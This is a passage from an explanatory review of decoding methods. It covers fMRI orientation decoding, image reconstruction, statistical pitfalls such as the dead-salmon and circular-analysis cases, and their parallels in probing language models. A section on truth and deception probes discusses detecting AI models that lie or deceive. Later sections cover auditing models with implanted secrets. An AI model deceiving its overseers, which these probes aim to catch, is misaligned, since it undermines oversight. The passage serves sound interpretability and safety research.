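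At the top of a ring-shaped window, the contrast changes vertically, while the brightness of vertical stripes changes horizontally. Because these directions are at right angles, vertical stripes produce the stronger response there. Horizontal stripes produce the stronger response at the sides for the same reason. The result looks like a preference for radial orientations. Roth and colleagues call this effect *stimulus vignetting*. They reproduced the radial map in a simulation of V1 in which each voxel summed the responses of all orientation filters with equal weight.

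Their calculation also predicted that a different window would reverse the preferences, so they placed gratings behind a pattern of either rings or wedges. The hypothetical responses below illustrate the prediction.

| Window | Stripes | Voxel for the area above the centre | Voxel for the area beside the centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rings | Vertical | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rings | Horizontal | 2 | 3 | −1 |
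| Wedges | Vertical | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Wedges | Horizontal | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A classifier trained with the rings learns that a positive difference means vertical stripes, so it gives the wrong answer every time with the wedges.

The fMRI results matched this prediction. Changing the window rotated the voxels' preferred orientations by 90 degrees. Classifiers trained and tested with the same window were accurate, but those tested with the other window performed below chance. When Roth and colleagues shifted the orientation labels for one window by 90 degrees, accuracy across windows was almost as high as within them.

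Accuracy below chance shows that the classifier relied mainly on a signal that reverses with the window, whereas accuracy at chance would have shown only that the patterns for the two windows had little in common. Vignetting affects the output of nonlinear filters, so a linear classifier that fails on the pixels can still use it in V1. This is why Kamitani and Tong's pixel test did not detect the problem.

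Roth and colleagues could not exclude other sources of orientation information. Their model's predictions for individual voxels correlated with the measured preferences at only 0.26 for one window and 0.20 for the other. Measurement noise would lower these correlations, but in *Framing orientation selectivity*, de Lange and Ekman (2018) consider them low enough that other signals could also contribute.

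### Evidence for a finer pattern

A radial map cannot distinguish two spirals whose lines cross every radius at 45 degrees, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Alink, Krugliak and colleagues (2013) decoded such spirals in 18 people in *fMRI orientation decoding in V1 does not require global maps*. They also divided the gratings and spirals into 36 tiles and swapped every other tile between the two stimuli of a pair. The resulting pairs looked alike overall but still had opposite orientations at every point, and a classifier could still tell them apart.

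The exchanged tiles show that decoding does not require two stimuli with different overall shapes. They are weaker evidence against a coarse map, which would still respond differently to the two orientations within each tile. The spirals rule out a radial map as the source of the signal, but not a general preference for vertical lines, for which Alink and colleagues also found evidence.

Their second study, *Local opposite orientation preferences in V1* (Alink, Walther and colleagues, 2017), tested the coarse maps more directly by examining small patches of V1, each covering part of one quarter of the visual field. In these patches, 56% of voxels preferred the more radial of two gratings and 44% preferred the tangential one, at right angles to it. If a radial map were the only source of information, all voxels in a patch should have preferred the radial grating, even if some responded more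 strongly than others.

Noise alone would make some voxels appear to prefer the tangential orientation, so Alink and colleagues selected the voxels using only the training data and tested the classifier on other data. If the tangential preferences had come from noise, they would not have recurred in the test data, and the classifier would have failed. They repeated the analysis with spirals, where the competing preferences were for vertical and horizontal lines.

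| Voxels used | Accuracy for gratings | Accuracy for spirals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 68% |
| With the preference that the coarse map predicts | 75% | 68% |
| With the opposite preference | 63% | 56% |

The success with the last group is good evidence that the coarse maps do not fully explain the decoding. Vignetting does not easily explain this success either, because both spirals meet the edges of the window at the same angle. However, the finer pattern could come from the columns, the blood vessels or both, and the evidence does not settle which. The opposite preferences also carried less information, particularly for spirals.

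### Natural scenes and the current position

Grating experiments make it hard to separate the effects of orientation from those of the window, because the same few stimuli appear behind the same window throughout. In *Natural scene sampling reveals reliable coarse-scale orientation tuning in human V1*, Roth, Kay and Merriam (2022) fitted two models to every voxel in recordings from eight people who had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs. One model had 8 parameters and could respond to position and spatial frequency but not to orientation, so any apparent orientation preference in its output had to come from vignetting. The other had 57 parameters and could also respond to orientation.

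On held-out photographs, both models explained about 3.1% of the variance on average. The larger model did better only in voxels with a strong signal, where orientation improved its predictions. Its orientation preferences changed smoothly across V1 and were roughly radial. The map of these preferences was almost the same after Roth, Kay and Merriam removed everything the smaller model could explain. When they fitted the larger model to the smaller model's predictions instead of the real data, the preferences were random.

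Their findings are strong evidence that V1 has a coarse orientation map of its own, in addition to vignetting. They write that this settles the debate, but the findings do not determine how much the map contributed to decoding in the earlier experiments with gratings. A smooth map is also compatible with a minority of voxels that have the opposite preference. The evidence therefore supports all three sources. Vignetting has a large effect with standard gratings, the coarse map is real but weak, and at least one careful experiment found finer information. How much each contributes probably depends on the stimuli and the scanner.

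De Lange and Ekman point out that the main conclusions of the 2005 studies do not depend on whether the signal was coarse or fine. In their second experiment, for example, Haynes and Rees masked the gratings so that people guessed the orientation correctly only 50.3% of the time, while a classifier using V1 activity was right about 57% of the time. V1 therefore responded differently to stimuli that people could not tell apart. It is less certain that V1 processes the *orientation* of invisible stimuli, because vignetting can make even neurons without a preferred orientation respond differently to different gratings.

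### Motion in V1 and V5/MT+

Researchers often compare decoding accuracy between regions to find out where the brain represents something. Kamitani and Tong did this for orientation and found that accuracy was highest in V1 and V2 and declined in later visual areas, as one would expect from recordings in monkeys.

The same comparison is misleading for the direction of motion. Ritchie and colleagues describe studies in which a classifier decoded direction better from V1 than from V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. Yet most cells in V5/MT+ encode direction, while fewer than half of V1 neurons are sensitive to motion, and V1 has columns for orientation but none for direction.

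A later study found a bias towards certain directions in the responses of V1 and the next two visual areas, V2 and V3, but not in V5/MT+. This bias appears to explain the difference in accuracy. A region can therefore have higher decoding accuracy because its responses vary at a scale the scanner can detect, even if another region has many more neurons that encode the property.

### Face identity in macaques

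Decoding can also fail where neurons clearly carry the information. Macaques have a series of small brain areas, called face patches, that respond selectively to faces. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) compared fMRI with electrode recordings in these areas in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System*. According to Neuroskeptic's *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, the monkeys saw the faces of five men from five angles. Four monkeys had electrodes and five were scanned, with one in both groups.

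A classifier could identify the viewing angle from fMRI patterns in every face patch, which agreed with the electrode recordings. It could not tell which man was shown, although neurons in the patches nearest the front of the brain encoded his identity very strongly. In one of these patches, called AL, neurons encoded both angle and identity, but the classifier could decode only the angle from fMRI.

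Dubois and colleagues attribute the failure to the arrangement of the neurons. Neurons that prefer the same angle tend to lie close together, whereas those that prefer the same face are more scattered. The effect of this difference is easy to estimate. Suppose that a voxel contains N neurons, and that the response of each differs by d between two faces, with a random sign. If the neurons form clusters of c neurons with the same sign, the typical difference in the voxel's average response is:

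d · √(c/N)

If all 100,000 neurons in a voxel have the same preference, the difference is d. With clusters of 1,000 neurons, it is d/10, and with fully scattered neurons it is about d/316. Noise from the scanner and head movements does not shrink in the same way, so it can easily hide the signal.

Failure to decode information from a region is therefore weak evidence that the region lacks it. Decoding the viewing angle showed that the recordings could reveal clustered information, but did not show whether they could reveal scattered information. To make a null result informative, a researcher would have to show that the method can detect a signal of the expected strength and arrangement, for example by adding a simulated signal to real recordings and decoding it.

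*Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area*, however, reports that fMRI can distinguish individual faces in humans. That experiment compared only two faces, both famous, so it differs from the macaque study in more than species.

### Codes that survive pooling

In *What the success of brain imaging implies about the neural code* (2017), Guest and Love asked what kind of code the brain must use for fMRI to work as well as it does, and identified two requirements.

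Differences in a neural code can be decoded only if they remain after the scanner adds up activity over space and time. Differences in firing rate can remain if neurons with similar preferences lie close together. The scanner cannot detect a code based on *burstiness*, in which a neuron signals a stronger stimulus by firing less evenly, without firing more often overall. A neuron that fires 5 times in each of two intervals adds 10 to the total, as does one that fires 10 times in the first and not at all in the second.

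The other requirement, *functional smoothness*, is that similar stimuli produce similar patterns. Researchers need this to recover how a region organises its contents from the similarities between its responses. Guest and Love show that a *factorial code* lacks it. In their example, a stimulus has three properties, A, B and C, each equal to 1 or −1. The code has eight entries: the three properties, their four products (AB, AC, BC and ABC) and a constant. Changing only A reverses four entries, and so does changing all three properties. In both cases the old and new patterns have a correlation of zero, so stimuli that differ in one property are as far apart as stimuli that differ in all three.

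A *hash function* has a similar effect. It assigns an arbitrary code to each item, so the patterns for two cats are no more alike than those for a cat and a truck.

This requirement applies more to similarity analysis than to decoding. If each voxel recorded one entry of the factorial code, a linear classifier could identify A perfectly from its entry, even though the similarities between patterns would carry no information about A. If the code were a hash function, a classifier could learn to recognise the items it was trained on but not generalise to new members of a category. The success of fMRI therefore shows that at least part of the brain's code is smooth, as Guest and Love acknowledge, but does not show what other kinds of code the brain might use.

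Guest and Love also examined artificial networks and found that functional smoothness breaks down in the later layers of deep networks. This problem comes from the code itself, so reading every unit exactly does not solve it. Researchers can also lose information by pooling a network's activity. For example, averaging a language model's initial word vectors over a sentence gives the same result for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" if the vectors do not include position. A probe's failure on such averages is not evidence about whether the model distinguishes the two sentences.

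### Probes for truth and deception

A probe on an artificial network can rely on a correlate of its label, much as the V1 classifiers relied on the window. For example, a researcher might train a probe on simple statements about cities to find out whether a language model represents truth. The true statements also combine words that often occur together, so the probe could be relying on word co-occurrence instead.

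| Statement | True | Familiar combination |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

Truth and familiarity coincide in the first two statements, so we can't tell from accuracy on statements like these which one the probe uses. A probe that relies on familiarity will get both negated statements wrong, because truth and familiarity have opposite values there. Reversing its answers would correct them, as shifting the orientation labels did for the V1 classifiers.

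A probe may use both truth and familiarity. Let t be 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let c be 1 for familiar combinations and −1 for unfamiliar ones. The probe's score is a·t + b·c plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and it classifies a statement as true if the score is positive. Its accuracy is Φ(a + b) on the original statements and Φ(a − b) on the negated ones, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

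| Weight of truth (a) | Weight of familiarity (b) | Original statements | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 98% | 16% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 98% | 84% |

The two probes are equally accurate on the original statements. The second puts a quarter of its total weight on familiarity but still performs well on the negated statements, so successful transfer does not prove that a probe detects only truth. The drop in the second probe's accuracy, from 98% on the original statements to 84% on the negated ones, is a sign that it also detects something else.

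In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early truth-probing methods and found that the probes failed to generalise in basic ways, including to negated statements.

A transfer test excludes only correlates whose relation to the label changes in the new data. If the researcher trains the probe on cities and tests it on chemical elements, a cue specific to geography will no longer predict truth, but familiar combinations of words will still tend to be true. Changing the format, for example from statements to questions with proposed answers, can also leave this correlate in place. Freeman and colleagues' blurred ring had the same weakness, because it removed the visible edge but kept the change in contrast that caused the effect.

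Researchers often obtain deceptive answers by instructing a model to lie, so a probe for deception could succeed by detecting the instruction instead of the deception. To separate the two, researchers need examples in which the model is told to lie but answers honestly, and others in which it deceives without being told to. The first kind is fairly easy to produce. The second is harder, because researchers have to establish that an answer was deceptive and not simply mistaken.

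## Flexible decoders and what they add

A decoder can predict a property that a brain region or network layer has not computed, because the decoder may do the missing computation itself. This risk grows with the decoder's *expressivity*, the range of mappings it can learn. A linear decoder can learn only weighted sums of its inputs, while a large neural network can learn almost any mapping if it has enough training data.

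In the earlier button task, for example, no weighted sum of neuron a (red) and neuron b (circles) identifies the correct button, but a decoder that can also multiply their responses identifies it every time. Its success shows that the two neurons carry the colour and the shape, but the decoder itself combines them.

### Decoding from the retina

The retina responds differently to a face and a house, so its activity contains the information needed to tell them apart. A flexible enough decoder could therefore recognise objects from retinal activity, even though the retina itself does not recognise objects. According to Ivanova and colleagues, neuroscientists sometimes call this problem "decoding from the retina".

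Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, a result known as the *data processing inequality*. If each stage of the visual system received input only from the stage before it, the retina would contain at least as much information about a viewed object as any later stage. An ideal decoder would then do at least as well on the retina as on any area of the cortex, so its accuracy could not show where the brain recognizes objects.

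The same applies to an artificial network. If no two input texts produce the same activity at any layer, each layer contains all the information in the text. An ideal probe would then be equally accurate at every layer and on the text itself.

In practice, accuracy differs between stages because decoders have limited training data and scanners capture activity in some areas better than in others. These differences reflect how easy a property is to learn or measure, so they are not evidence that a later stage has gained information.

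### Limiting or measuring expressivity

Neuroscientists usually allow only linear decoders. They reason that a neuron roughly sums its weighted inputs, so the next stage of the brain could extract anything a linear decoder can. A linear decoder should fail to distinguish most objects from retinal activity, but succeed in areas where the objects are already easy to separate.

Machine learning researchers often have far more labelled data than neuroscientists, which makes flexible probes practical. Two methods, proposed in 2019 and 2020, measure what such a probe contributes.

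Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced *control tasks*, which measure how much a probe can memorise. Suppose the real task is to identify each word's part of speech. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" is always a 7 and "run" is always a 2, and trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The labels don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise each word's label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

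If a linear probe reached 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 65% on random labels, for example, its selectivity would be 30 percentage points. A more flexible probe that reached 96% and 90% would have a selectivity of only 6 points. Its slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech would be weak evidence about the layer, because the probe could have memorised most of the answers, although low selectivity does not prove that it did.

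Voita and Titov (2020) instead measured *description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activation vectors. In one version, the sender transmits a first block of labels without any prediction, and both sides train the same probe on that block. The probe then predicts the next block, and sending each label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. Both sides retrain the probe after each block.

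Suppose there are 1,000 labels, each with two equally likely values, and the first 100 take one bit each to encode. In layer A, the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after that, for a total of about 237 bits. In layer B, the probability is only 0.6 until the probe has seen 500 labels and 0.9 afterwards, for a total of about 471 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the property is easier to extract from layer A. Random labels would take at least 1,000 bits on average in either layer.

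### Matching the probe to the question

Ivanova and colleagues argue that no single level of expressivity is right, because researchers use probes for different purposes. They distinguish five.

| Research goal | Direction | Expressivity |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether a feature is predictable at all | Decoder | Unlimited |
| Compare two sets of features as accounts of the activity | Encoder | No fixed limit, but the sets should be similarly complex |
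| Find activity to change in an intervention | Either | No fixed limit |
| Find out whether later stages could easily use a feature | Decoder | Similar to that of the later stage |
| Describe how the system arranges a feature | Either | As simple as possible |

Feature sets need to be similarly complex for a comparison of their predictions to be informative. In an extreme case, a set that lists every letter of a sentence will almost certainly predict a layer's activity better than a set of grammatical labels, but this reveals little about what the layer represents.

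They also object to treating linear decoding as the standard test of what later stages can use. Many computations in the branches of real neurons are nonlinear, and so are most transformations between the layers of a language model. In the button task, two rectifier units in the next layer could compute max(0, a − b) and max(0, b − a), whose sum identifies the button. A linear probe on a and b would fail to identify the button, although the network needs only one more layer to compute it.

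This objection is sound, but meeting it makes probes harder to design, because the researcher has to know what the next stage can compute. In an artificial network, the researcher can at least inspect that stage. Restricting probes to linear ones is still useful for describing structure, because it is informative to find that a highly nonlinear network has arranged a feature so that a weighted sum can recover it.

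### Reconstructing pictures from brain activity

Some decoders now produce a detailed picture of what a person in the scanner is looking at. Usually, a regression (often linear) predicts image features from the voxels, and a generator then turns these features into a picture. In many recent methods, the features come from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and the generator is a diffusion model, which gradually turns random noise into an image.

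Even if the regression is simple, the generator has learned from a vast number of pictures what a plausible picture looks like, so it can add details that were never in the brain data. Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity*, examined two such methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction and Brain-Diffuser, and found that what the generator adds accounts for much of their apparent success.

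Both methods produced good results on the Natural Scenes Dataset, which they were designed for. When Shirakawa and colleagues applied them to a dataset whose training and test pictures did not overlap in content, the output images still looked realistic but were often wrong. Even simple geometric shapes came out as realistic pictures of something else.

The original dataset is less varied than its size suggests. It has about 30,000 brain recordings per person, but the CLIP text features of the pictures form only about 40 clusters, each of which can be described by a single word such as "giraffe" or "tennis". The same clusters appear in the training and test sets, so a method could do well by identifying the cluster and generating a typical picture from it.

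To test this, they removed one cluster at a time from the training data and tried to decode that cluster's pictures. The predicted features usually moved to other clusters, and for many clusters the method never identified the right one. Yet accuracy often stayed above 50% on the standard pairwise test, in which the prediction only has to be closer to the correct picture than to one other test picture. For example, if the predicted features for a skiing picture matched surfing, they could still be closer to skiing than to a plate of food.

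A property of linear regression helps to explain these failures. The predicted features ŷ are always a weighted sum of the features of the N training pictures:

ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + m_N y_N

Brain activity determines only the weights m. If a feature is zero in every training picture, it is zero in every prediction, whatever the person sees. If the training pictures form 40 tight clusters, the predictions stay close to a space of at most 40 dimensions, however many features there are. Shirakawa and colleagues call this *output dimension collapse*. In their simulations, decoders trained on more clusters could predict new ones, so the collapse is not inherent in decoding.

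Even when the generators received the true features of a picture, as if the decoding had been perfect, they produced an image that had similar content but did not closely resemble the original.

### Convincing images from shuffled data

The StableDiffusionReconstruction study generated five images for each test picture and showed the one most similar to the original. The Brain-Diffuser study did not select images this way. Shirakawa and colleagues repeated the selection after shuffling each voxel's values across the test pictures, which removed any relation between the activity and the picture, and still obtained convincing examples.

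A rough calculation shows how selection can do this. If each image falls at random into one of 40 equally common clusters, a single attempt matches the right cluster 2.5% of the time. The chance of at least one match in five attempts is 1 − (39/40)⁵, or about 12%. Among 1,000 test pictures, about 120 would have a match, which is more than a figure needs.

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) measure the strength of the evidence from a convincing image by dividing the probability of getting one if it reflects the brain data by the probability if it does not. In their illustration, the probability of a realistic image is 0.95 if it reflects the data and 0.90 if it does not, so the ratio is only 1.06. If the test is instead whether the image can be used to identify the correct picture among 100 similar candidates, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.01, and the ratio is 90.

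They also use the data processing inequality to argue that a better generator can improve the guess, for example by making the sky blue, but cannot add information about what this person saw.

An identification test can also mislead if it uses the same features as the reconstruction. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite a reanalysis they co-wrote of images generated from decoded CLIP features alone. In pairwise comparisons, the images matched the correct picture about 75% of the time when measured by CLIP features, but close to chance when measured by pixel correlation.

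The review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026) describes the same danger for pictures that people only imagine. As the brain data contribute less, the output approaches the generator's typical picture for the category. The review proposes running the whole method on data without a signal as a check.

Other results show that real reconstruction is possible. Shirakawa and colleagues point to an experiment by Miyawaki and colleagues, who trained decoders on 400 random patterns out of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible on a 10 × 10 grid of black or white squares. They predicted the contrast at each location separately and combined the predictions to reconstruct crosses and letters that were not in the training set.

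An older method called iCNN, which uses features from an image classifier, also gave recognisable results on both datasets in the 2024 study. Kamitani helped develop iCNN and the method for black-and-white patterns, so this comparison is not independent. But its main point is that a reconstruction is good evidence when it succeeds on content that neither the training pictures nor the generator's biases could have supplied, and this holds whichever method is best.

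### Describing a language model's activations in words

A language model can also serve as a decoder for another language model, called the target. This decoder, or *verbalizer*, is usually a copy of the target. It receives activation vectors in place of some of its input words, then describes them or answers questions about them. A correct answer may come from the verbalizer's own extensive knowledge of the world rather than from the activations, just as a realistic sky may come from the image generator.

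Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They used questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, without any activations.

| Model | Trained verbalizer | Untrained verbalizer | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
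| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Answers based on the input text alone were at least as accurate as the verbalizers'. They may still have used the activations, but we cannot tell from these questions whether the verbalizers revealed anything beyond the text. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. On most tasks, answers based on the reconstructed text were about as accurate as the trained verbalizer's. A verbalizer could therefore be answering by recovering the text and using its own knowledge.

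To separate the two sources, they trained target models on biographies of invented people, so that only the target had learned the facts. When the people's attributes were invented too, both kinds of verbalizer scored zero, though this was a demanding test because neither had been trained on the correct answers. The reverse experiment, in which only the verbalizer had learned the biographies, is more informative. The trained version still gave the "correct" answer to 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but the target could not have supplied the facts.

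Later experiments show that verbalizers can recover information that is not in the target model's prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples from several kinds of task. They then fine-tuned target models on facts about fictional people, such as a favourite food, assigned so that the names gave no clue to the facts. They asked the verbalizers about these facts when the target's prompt contained only a name. The verbalizers for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly.

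These oracles had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, so they could not have learned the facts in training. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles' guesses are often wrong and come with no indication of uncertainty. Even in the best result, about two thirds of the answers were wrong.

A simple control is to keep the text fixed and change the target. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes three versions of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. All three processed the same text, and the same verbalizer named each version's word at 12% to 25% of the positions. A verbalizer that only reconstructed the text would have given the same answer for all three.

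Such figures should be compared with a false positive rate. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that verbalizers rarely named the wrong model's word, except for common words. For one model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions where it was not the right answer, so naming "book" correctly would be weak evidence.

### Descriptions that can be useful and false

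*Natural language autoencoders* can be trained without questions that have known answers. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation vector into a short text, and a second model, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from that text alone. Both are trained to reduce the reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used the method to audit the language model Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

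In one case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. This led the researchers to search for and find faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with foreign-language answers.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the model's activity. When they edited a description to replace a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", the model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. This is evidence that the descriptions can capture something that affects the output. But the descriptions contained many false details, and general themes were more reliable than names or quotations.

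Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured usefulness and accuracy separately for four published autoencoders in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. A judge who saw only the description could pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. Yet the original text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. For a sentence about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave the name as both "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". An unsupported claim could still describe something the model inferred, but this is hard to argue for an invented name.

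Reconstruction does not prevent such errors, because a false description can still identify an activation vector. If the verbalizer always describes texts about dogs as texts about ships, the reconstructor can learn that "ships" means dogs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) makes this distinction between identifying an activation and describing it truthfully.

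*How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) compares two autoencoders, one trained on deliberately false descriptions and the other on normal ones. Both were then trained to reconstruct activations. The autoencoder trained on false descriptions explained 68% of the variance in the activations, compared with 70% for the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. During reconstruction training, the share of the normal autoencoder's claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6%.

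This may be partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which helps reconstruction a great deal. The experiment used one small model, and a much larger share of the claims made by the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 are plausible. Still, the experiment shows that a good reconstruction score does not establish that the descriptions are true.

A description can also be accurate without helping to explain what the model does. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* by asking an AI agent to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in 1 of 30.

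The agent saw the original conversation and could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of these tools made its predictions more accurate than they were with the conversation alone. This finding is more credible because the team included developers of the first two tools. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted secrets, where the conversation revealed little. In the new test, the tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. But among the changes that affected behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

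## Chance levels, null models and false discoveries

A decoding result means little until the analyst knows how well the same analysis would perform without a relevant signal. Brain imaging researchers long underestimated that performance because they used small test sets, ran many tests and chose voxels using the same data they then tested them on. Interpretability researchers can avoid all three errors fairly easily, but they also need a different baseline, because even an untrained network carries information about its input.

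### Small test sets

When there are few test trials, guessing between two equally frequent conditions often scores above 50%. With 40 trials, guessing gets at least 24 right (60%) about 13% of the time. The number of correct guesses follows a binomial distribution, from which we can calculate the lowest score that guessing would reach at most 5% of the time.

| Test trials | Correct answers needed | Accuracy needed |
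|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 26 | 65% |
| 100 | 59 | 59% |
| 400 | 217 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 5,083 | 51% |

Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) drew attention to this problem by running common classifiers on random data. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports that some classifiers reached 70% accuracy on small datasets with two classes and uninformative labels. Combrisson and Jerbi published a table of the accuracy needed for statistical significance at each sample size. Their advice amounts to running an ordinary significance test instead of comparing the accuracy with 50% by eye.

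The binomial calculation assumes that the predictions are independent. Cross-validation violates this assumption because each trial helps train the classifiers that predict other trials. Teaching slides from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) therefore recommend a *permutation test* for cross-validated accuracies. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the condition labels and reruns the whole analysis to see what accuracies arise when the labels are unrelated to the activity.

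A permutation test also handles unequal classes. In *Noise correlations in the human brain and their impact on pattern classification* (Bejjanki, Azeredo da Silveira and colleagues, 2017), a classifier had to distinguish faces, scenes and blank periods. The researchers estimated chance by shuffling the labels 10,000 times, because there were more blank periods than faces or scenes and chance was therefore not 33%. If half the samples in such a study were blank, a classifier that always answered "blank" would score 50%.

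Repeating cross-validation with different splits does not enlarge the sample. A hundred repetitions with 40 trials produce 4,000 predictions, all from the same 40 trials.

### Many tests

If an analyst tests 1,000 independent searchlights at the 5% level and none contains any information, about 50 will still appear significant. Real searchlights overlap, so the expected number of false positives is the same, but they occur in clumps that are easy to mistake for active brain regions.

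The best-known demonstration is a 2009 conference poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They scanned a dead salmon while showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what the people were feeling. They compared the photographs with rest in a conventional voxel-wise test, but a searchlight analysis carries the same risk of false positives.

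The salmon study used a threshold of p < 0.001 and required at least three adjacent voxels. Many researchers considered such thresholds strict enough without a formal correction. A cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity passed, as did a smaller one in its spinal column. In a typical scan of 130,000 voxels, about 130 would pass p < 0.001 by chance.

Bennett and colleagues repeated the test with two standard corrections:

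- The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false hit in the whole set of tests. The simplest way to keep it below 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 1,000 searchlights, each would have to reach p < 0.00005. Bennett and colleagues used a less strict method that takes the smoothness of the data into account.
- The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false hits among all hits. To keep it below 5%, the analyst sorts the p values and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests. The k smallest then count as hits. With 1,000 tests, ten hits require the tenth smallest p value to be at most 0.0005.

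Neither correction left any active voxels in the salmon, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed both rates to 25%.

The software for these corrections already existed, but many researchers did not use it. Bennett and colleagues found that between 60% and 75% of the fMRI papers published in each of five journals in 2008 had corrected for multiple tests. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 presenters had done so.

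### Choosing and testing voxels on the same data

*Circular analysis*, or "double dipping", means selecting part of the data because it shows an effect and then measuring that effect in the same data. A voxel is more likely to be selected if noise happens to increase its apparent effect, so the measured effect is too large.

Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, investigated studies that correlated brain activity with traits such as anxiety across people. Some reported correlations above 0.8. Measurement error limits how high such a correlation can be expected to go:

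expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Vul and colleagues estimated the reliability of personality scales at about 0.8 and of fMRI measures at no more than about 0.7, so even a perfect underlying relation should give a measured correlation of only about 0.75.

When surveyed about how they had calculated their results, the researchers behind 53 of 55 articles replied. In 28 of these articles, they had correlated a trait with activity in each voxel separately, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Most of the implausibly high correlations came from this group.

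Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise for 10 people and 10,000 voxels, then kept the voxels that correlated positively with a random trait at p < 0.01. With ten people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, and dozens pass by chance. Averaging these voxels cancels much of the noise unrelated to the trait, so the average correlates with the trait even more strongly than the individual voxels do.

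Selection can also create a difference between groups. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which activity in one brain area correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while another area showed the opposite pattern. The researchers had chosen the first area for its correlation in men and the second for its correlation in women, so random data could have produced the same result.

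*Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) showed that noise can produce spurious effects in pattern analysis as well as in univariate analysis. Cross-validation does not prevent this if the analyst selects the voxels before splitting the data. Suppose an experiment has 20 trials per condition and 10,000 voxels of independent noise, and the analyst keeps the 100 voxels that differ most between the conditions over all 40 trials. In each of these voxels, the conditions differ by at least about 0.85 standard deviations. On average, the difference is as large in the test trials as in the training trials, because both contributed to the selection. By the √n rule from the two-voxel example, the conditions differ by more than eight standard deviations when the 100 voxels are combined. A classifier would therefore get almost every test trial right, although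 the data contain no signal.

A permutation test detects this error only if the analyst repeats the voxel selection after every shuffle. If the selection stays fixed, accuracy on the shuffled data is about 50%, and the false result looks highly significant.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, according to Begley's *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*. Some of these papers' conclusions may still be correct, because the circularity may have caused only a small distortion or affected only a minor result.

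Nichols and Poline (2009) objected that Vul and colleagues had overstated their case and cast unfair suspicion on sound methods, and argued that the valid points were already familiar to the field. The two sides were partly discussing different questions. If an analyst has corrected properly for the number of voxels, a significant correlation is evidence that some relation exists, as Vul and colleagues accept in principle. But the size of the correlation in the selected voxels is still inflated, and readers usually took it as a measure of the relation's strength.
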